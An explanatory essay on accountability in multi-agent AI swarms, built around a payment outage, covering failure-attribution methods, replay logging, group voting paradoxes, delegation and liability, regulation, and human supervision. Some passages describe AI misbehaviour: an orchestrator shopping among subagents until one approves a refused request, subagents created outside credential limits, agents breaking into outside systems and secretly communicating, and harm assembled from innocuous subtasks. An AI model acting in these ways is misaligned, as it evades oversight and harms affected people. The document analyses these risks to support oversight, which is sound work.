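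The chain has no advantage over a single agent in this case. It does the same work in the same order, but adds the overhead of handoffs, each of which may lose information. It would make sense only if the evidence didn't fit into one context window, or if the agent that tests the fix needed permissions that the agent reading the logs shouldn't have.

The token bill hardly matters during the failure, because even the vote costs less than one minute of lost payments. It matters much more in routine work. Parallel division saves ten minutes but costs about €28 more in tokens than one agent, so it is worth using only if each minute of delay costs more than about €3. If the company found the same fault on a test system overnight, with no customers waiting, it should use one agent.

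With these figures, a vote beats parallel division if a wrong decision costs more than about €22,000, for instance because withdrawing the release would corrupt customers' records. The company could also combine the two by having several agents gather the evidence once and five others vote on what it means. This adds perhaps a minute and a few euros, and is worth it if the vote lowers the chance of a wrong decision by at least 3.5 percentage points. But the five voters would all read the same reports, so if the trace agent left out the decisive line, they would probably all miss it.

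## Who answers for a decision that many agents made

Suppose the trace agent does leave out the decisive line, which showed that every failed payment had stopped at the bank. The voters blame the release, the orchestrator withdraws it, and payments keep failing for another half hour. Afterwards the company will want to know which step caused the mistake, what reasons the group had, and who must answer for the result. The trace agent may have caused the wrong decision, and the voters may have had sensible reasons for it, but the company can't sue or dismiss any of these agents.

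### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a swarm to fail. Researchers usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In this case, the decisive error is the trace agent's report, provided the voters would have blamed the bank if they had seen the missing line.

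The standard dataset, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which people marked the agent and step at fault. Language models looked for the error by reading the whole record at once, by reading it one step at a time, or by repeatedly narrowing it to the half they thought contained the error. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Figures in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imply that always blaming the first step would find the right step about 12% of the time, only slightly less often than the best method.

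Later methods do much better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map and picks the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The map connects the three steps, and comparing the table with what the second agent took from it shows that the error was made at step 16.

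The table gives results with one model, GLM-5.2, on Who&When and on part of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro.

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

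DeFA still misses the exact step in nearly half of the Who&When runs. Its advantage over the simpler method of reading the whole record at once is mostly in finding the exact step, since DeFA comes within three steps of the error 71.7% of the time and the simpler method does so 68.5% of the time. The simpler method may be good enough for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

Scores on the newer dataset are higher partly because of its design. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. The true cause is therefore known, which is an advantage over human labels. But Jin and colleagues report that picking a step at random is right 26% of the time on its text runs, compared with 16% and 6% on the two halves of Who&When. Their method, which ranks steps by a model's internal activity,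 found the error in 91% of the newer runs after training on others from the same dataset, but in only 45% and 33% of runs on the two halves of Who&When. Inserted errors may have a recognisable style that natural ones lack, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to what a company would see.

Some of the answers marked wrong may also be defensible. In the payment case, one engineer might blame the trace agent for leaving out the line, and another might blame the orchestrator for never asking where the payments had stopped. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable attributions. It finds that models do well when they answer several times and the scoring allows for more than one view, though that test is also easier to pass.

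A group that votes can make a wrong decision without any decisive error. If five agents vote 3–2 to withdraw a sound release, correcting any one of the three would have changed the result, and none of them voted before the others. If they vote 4–1, correcting one agent changes nothing, so by the definition no agent caused the failure, even though more of them were wrong.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a method for such cases based on Shapley values from game theory. The method adds the four mistaken votes one at a time, in every possible order, and each agent's share of the blame is the fraction of orders in which its vote tips the result. The third mistaken vote always tips it, and each agent is third in a quarter of the orders, so each receives a quarter of the blame. This is a fair way to divide responsibility among voters who erred separately, but when all four erred because of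 the same bad report, it makes more sense to correct the report.

### What a log must record

The missing line caused the wrong decision if the vote would have gone differently with the line included. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can establish this by reading the record. An investigator has to restore the swarm to the moment before the vote, add only the missing line to the report, let the agents continue, and compare the result with runs in which the report stays the same.

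This requires more than a transcript. The table's first three rows follow Pakhomov and Nijkamp, and the last follows the Australian government's report on multi-agent risks.

| What to save | In the payment case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| State of the environment | Files, settings, database contents, the bank's status page at the time | Otherwise the agents rerun the task in a different world |
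| State of the running programs | Open connections, position in any sequence of random numbers | Otherwise an identical snapshot can produce different events |
| What each agent had in its context | Instructions, messages and tool results, in order and with their sources | It shows whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it |
| Identity and authority | An identifier for each running agent, its permissions and its owner | It connects the step to a person or organisation |

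The second row is easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each with a simple fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another when they started from the same random seed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots lacked the program's position in its random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Checking only the final result would have missed it too, because the program retried failed tools and always reached the same result. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences matter when a language model makes the decisions.

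The source of each message matters too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from elsewhere than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. A log that merges all text into one stream does not record where each message came from.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a supplier's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs. The investigator then has to compare groups of runs. Suppose the swarm wrongly withdraws the release in 16 of 20 reruns with the original report and in 5 of 20 with the missing line restored. The omission then raised the chance of a wrong decision from about 25% to about 80%. This is good evidence that the omission mattered, but it can't show whether the swarm would have decided correctly on the day if the report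 had included the line.

To measure the full effect of the trace agent's report, the investigator also has to start the rerun from before the report was written. If another agent had already raised the database's connection limit because of the report, correcting the report alone would leave the limit raised.

*SAFARI* (2026) notes that records of agents' work now exceed even the largest context windows, and gives the investigating model tools to search the record in pieces. Complete logs of a payment failure would also contain customers' data, so the company has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

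### When a group has no consistent reasons

A replay can show that better information would have changed the decision, but not what the group's reasons were. A group that votes may have no consistent reasons, even when each member's reasons are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars had already noticed in courts with several judges.

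Suppose three agents agree that the company should withdraw the release only if the release caused the fault and withdrawing it is safe.

| | The release caused the fault | Withdrawal is safe | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Two agents think the release is to blame, and two think withdrawal is safe, so each premise has a majority. A majority still rejects the conclusion that follows, which is to withdraw the release, even though each agent's own views are consistent. If the manager asks why the release is still running, the group cannot give a reason that a majority supports.

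List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting methods share this problem with simple majority voting. On connected questions like these, a method will sometimes produce an inconsistent or incomplete set of judgements if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each voter, gives every voter equal weight, and decides every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement. A group that wants consistent reasons has to give up one of these conditions, usually the last.

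One solution is to vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results, which here means withdrawing the release. Another is to vote only on the conclusion, which leaves the release running. To compare them, suppose each of three agents judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently of everything else. The table gives the chance of reaching the right decision under each method.

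| What is true | Right decision | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release caused the fault and withdrawal is safe | Withdraw | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of the two is true | Keep | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither is true | Keep | 95.3% | 97.7% |

A group is more likely to withdraw a bad release if it votes on the premises than if it votes on the conclusion, but it is also more likely to make a mistaken withdrawal. If the four combinations of true and false premises are equally common, each method is right about 81% of the time. For a small group, the choice therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a mistaken withdrawal could corrupt customers' records, the company should probably use a vote on the conclusion.

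Voting on the premises works much better for large groups. A group of 21 agents correctly withdraws a bad release about 95% of the time if it votes on the premises, but only about 46% of the time if it votes on the conclusion. An agent supports withdrawal only if it accepts both premises, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because this is just under half, adding voters to a vote on the conclusion makes the majority slightly less likely to be right.

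Voting on premises gives power to whoever writes them, a drawback the table doesn't show. An orchestrator could split "withdrawal is safe" into "the old version can read the new tables" and "nobody urgently needs the refund fix". If one of three agents doubts only the first premise and another doubts only the second, each premise passes by two votes to one, even though two of the three agents think withdrawal is unsafe. The company should therefore decide which premises to use before the agents vote. It should also check premises directly where it can, instead of relying on a vote. For example, the database team can find out whether the old version reads the new tables.

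In either case, the log should contain every agent's judgement on every premise, along with the evidence for it. An orchestrator asked afterwards to explain a vote can easily write a convincing justification that no majority supported.

### Approving what a single agent would refuse

Groups can also differ from their members in what they are willing to do. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian and colleagues gave six models moral dilemmas to consider alone or in discussions of two or three agents. In groups, every model found it more acceptable to harm one person directly in order to help others. This is worrying for anyone who relies on discussion as a safeguard. But the cases were imaginary, many people think it can be right to harm one person to save several, and the study doesn't show that groups carry out harmful acts that single agents refuse.

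The decision rule may matter as much as the discussion. Suppose each agent independently refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, so that one agent acting alone would approve it 10% of the time. A majority of five would approve it less than 1% of the time. But if the orchestrator needs only one willing subagent and can ask ten, it will find one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A harness can prevent this search by treating a refusal as final until a person reviews it.

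A swarm can also cause harm that no agent approved. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that a harmful aim may become visible only when someone combines the results of harmless-looking subtasks. One agent might export the failed payments, a second might match the card numbers to names, and a third might publish a file for "the support team" on an open web page. Each would be following a reasonable instruction, and only an agent that saw the whole plan could object.

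An agent that isn't allowed to change the live service can ask one that is, and the second agent may treat the request as authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authority at every privileged action, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that a principal approved it.

### Passing authority down and responsibility up

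In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Swarms make the problem worse. The wrong withdrawal depended on the engineers who set up the swarm, the manager who let it act, the supplier of the model and more than a dozen model calls, so everyone involved can truthfully say that the outcome also depended on someone else.

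Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that an agent that delegates work should pass on less authority than it has but remain accountable for the whole task. If the orchestrator may read all the company's logs, it should give the trace agent access only to the traces that agent needs, and only for as long as it needs them. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A holds B liable for C's mistakes, and B has to seek compensation from C.

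A cannot inspect everything C does, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement of what it found. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that the check was sound. In the payment case, the trace agent's incomplete report could have carried a valid signature.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks". At a set point, an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. Suppose the orchestrator wants to hire another company's agent to repair the database. Either the orchestrator's operator agrees in advance to pay for any damage the outside agent does, or the orchestrator has to wait for the manager's approval while payments keep failing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest stricter rules for actions that can't be undone.

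Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments with these proposals. Liability is also useful only if someone behind each link in the chain can pay. If the payment company runs all the agents, every link leads back to the company, so passing liability between agents has no legal or financial effect. The scheme is more useful between organisations, where contracts can specify who pays. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents could post a financial bond before starting work, though a person or company would have to provide the money.

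The limits on authority are easier to put into practice. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several kinds of delegation that software can check while agents are running. The payment company could combine four of them:

- **Condition:** the orchestrator may withdraw the release only after the database team has confirmed that the old version works.
- **Depth:** it may give subagents access to the logs, but they may not pass that access on.
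- **Time:** its authority expires at 16:00.
- **Several principals:** deleting any data requires approval from two out of three managers.

Such rules work only if agents cannot get around them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for agents, points out that a subagent created outside the official interface has no delegated credential. The limits in a credential therefore don't bind that subagent, and protection depends on other systems refusing to deal with it.

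The same work holds that a person who approves an action without evaluating it is still responsible for the approval, as the law would hold anyone who signs a document unread. That is reasonable if the person had the time and information to make a real decision, but less so if the manager gets 200 requests an hour. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no meaningful control is there mainly to take the blame. A fair rule would hold the manager responsible for careless approvals and the company responsible for giving the manager an impossible job.

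### What governments and courts expect

The Australian government's August 2026 report distinguishes between failing to identify which agent caused an outcome and failing to connect a known agent to an accountable person. The second can happen when several agents share one login, or when one agent serves many people and the log doesn't show whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues consider this solvable within one organisation using existing identity-management technology. They recommend giving every running agent its own identifier, linked to a named owner. They also advise companies to assign accountability in advance instead of relying on finding a single culprit after something goes wrong.

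They are less optimistic about agents from different organisations. Companies that share a platform can agree on who pays and how to settle disputes, but no single company can see or control the whole system. On the open internet there may be no agreement at all. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. If the payment company's agent and the bank's agent each reacted sensibly to the other but together charged a customer twice, both companies could easily refuse to help.

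Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what agents can do before deploying them, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users use agents responsibly. It also says people should approve significant actions at defined checkpoints. Like the Australian report, it is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

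An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot order it to pay damages. Claims go to the people and companies behind it, mostly under long-standing law on contracts, negligence and defective products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered a company to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that they were not at fault.

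The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who can get a loan. Once its rules for these uses apply, organisations that deploy such systems will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A swarm that repairs a payment service would probably not count as high-risk.

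In the example, customers can complain to the company whichever agent made the mistake. How much the company can recover from the supplier of the model or the harness depends on the contract, local law and whether it can show from its logs what went wrong.

### Whether people can supervise a large swarm

All of this assumes that some person can still control the agents. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that nobody can control a large swarm. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He points to incidents in 2026 in which agents broke into outside systems. In one of them, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. He also doubts that having agents monitor each other would solve the problem.

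Davenport is right that people can't read everything. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. A person who read one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 937 days, or about four working years, to read them all. Davenport's limit of ten is much less certain. Davenport offers no measurements for it, and Tomašev and colleagues note that the number of workers one manager can supervise depends on the task and on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a thousand agents that can only read logs may need less attention than one agent that can delete a database.

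The opposing view is that people don't need to follow every step. They can set the goal, limit what agents can do, approve the few actions that matter most and inspect a sample of the rest. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and sending irreversible, unusual or high-impact ones to people. If a careful review takes three minutes, one manager can do 20 an hour. When requests arrive faster than that, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers, because a tired reviewer is likely to approve almost anything.

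Sampling works well for common problems. If 1% of 10,000 actions are faulty, a reviewer who inspects 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 10,000 is disastrous, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it. So a company can rely on samples to measure routine quality, but it needs permissions to prevent rare disasters. Davenport's incidents are most relevant here, because permissions can't prevent those disasters if agents have found a way around them.

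A ban based on numbers would also be hard to apply, because a company could replace 100 agents working for an hour with ten working for ten hours, and their supervisors would have just as much to read. The ban would also stop some harmless work, such as searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Limiting what a swarm can reach and requiring that someone be able to stop it would address the danger more directly, but regulators would have to judge whether those controls work, which is harder than counting agents.

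Reid and colleagues suggest that companies test their supervision by slipping known bad actions into the approval queue, then comparing how many of them reviewers catch under a normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time. The payment company, for example, could occasionally send the manager a fake request to withdraw a healthy release. If the manager approves most of these requests, he or she will take the blame for bad decisions without really supervising them. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access and reverse its actions.
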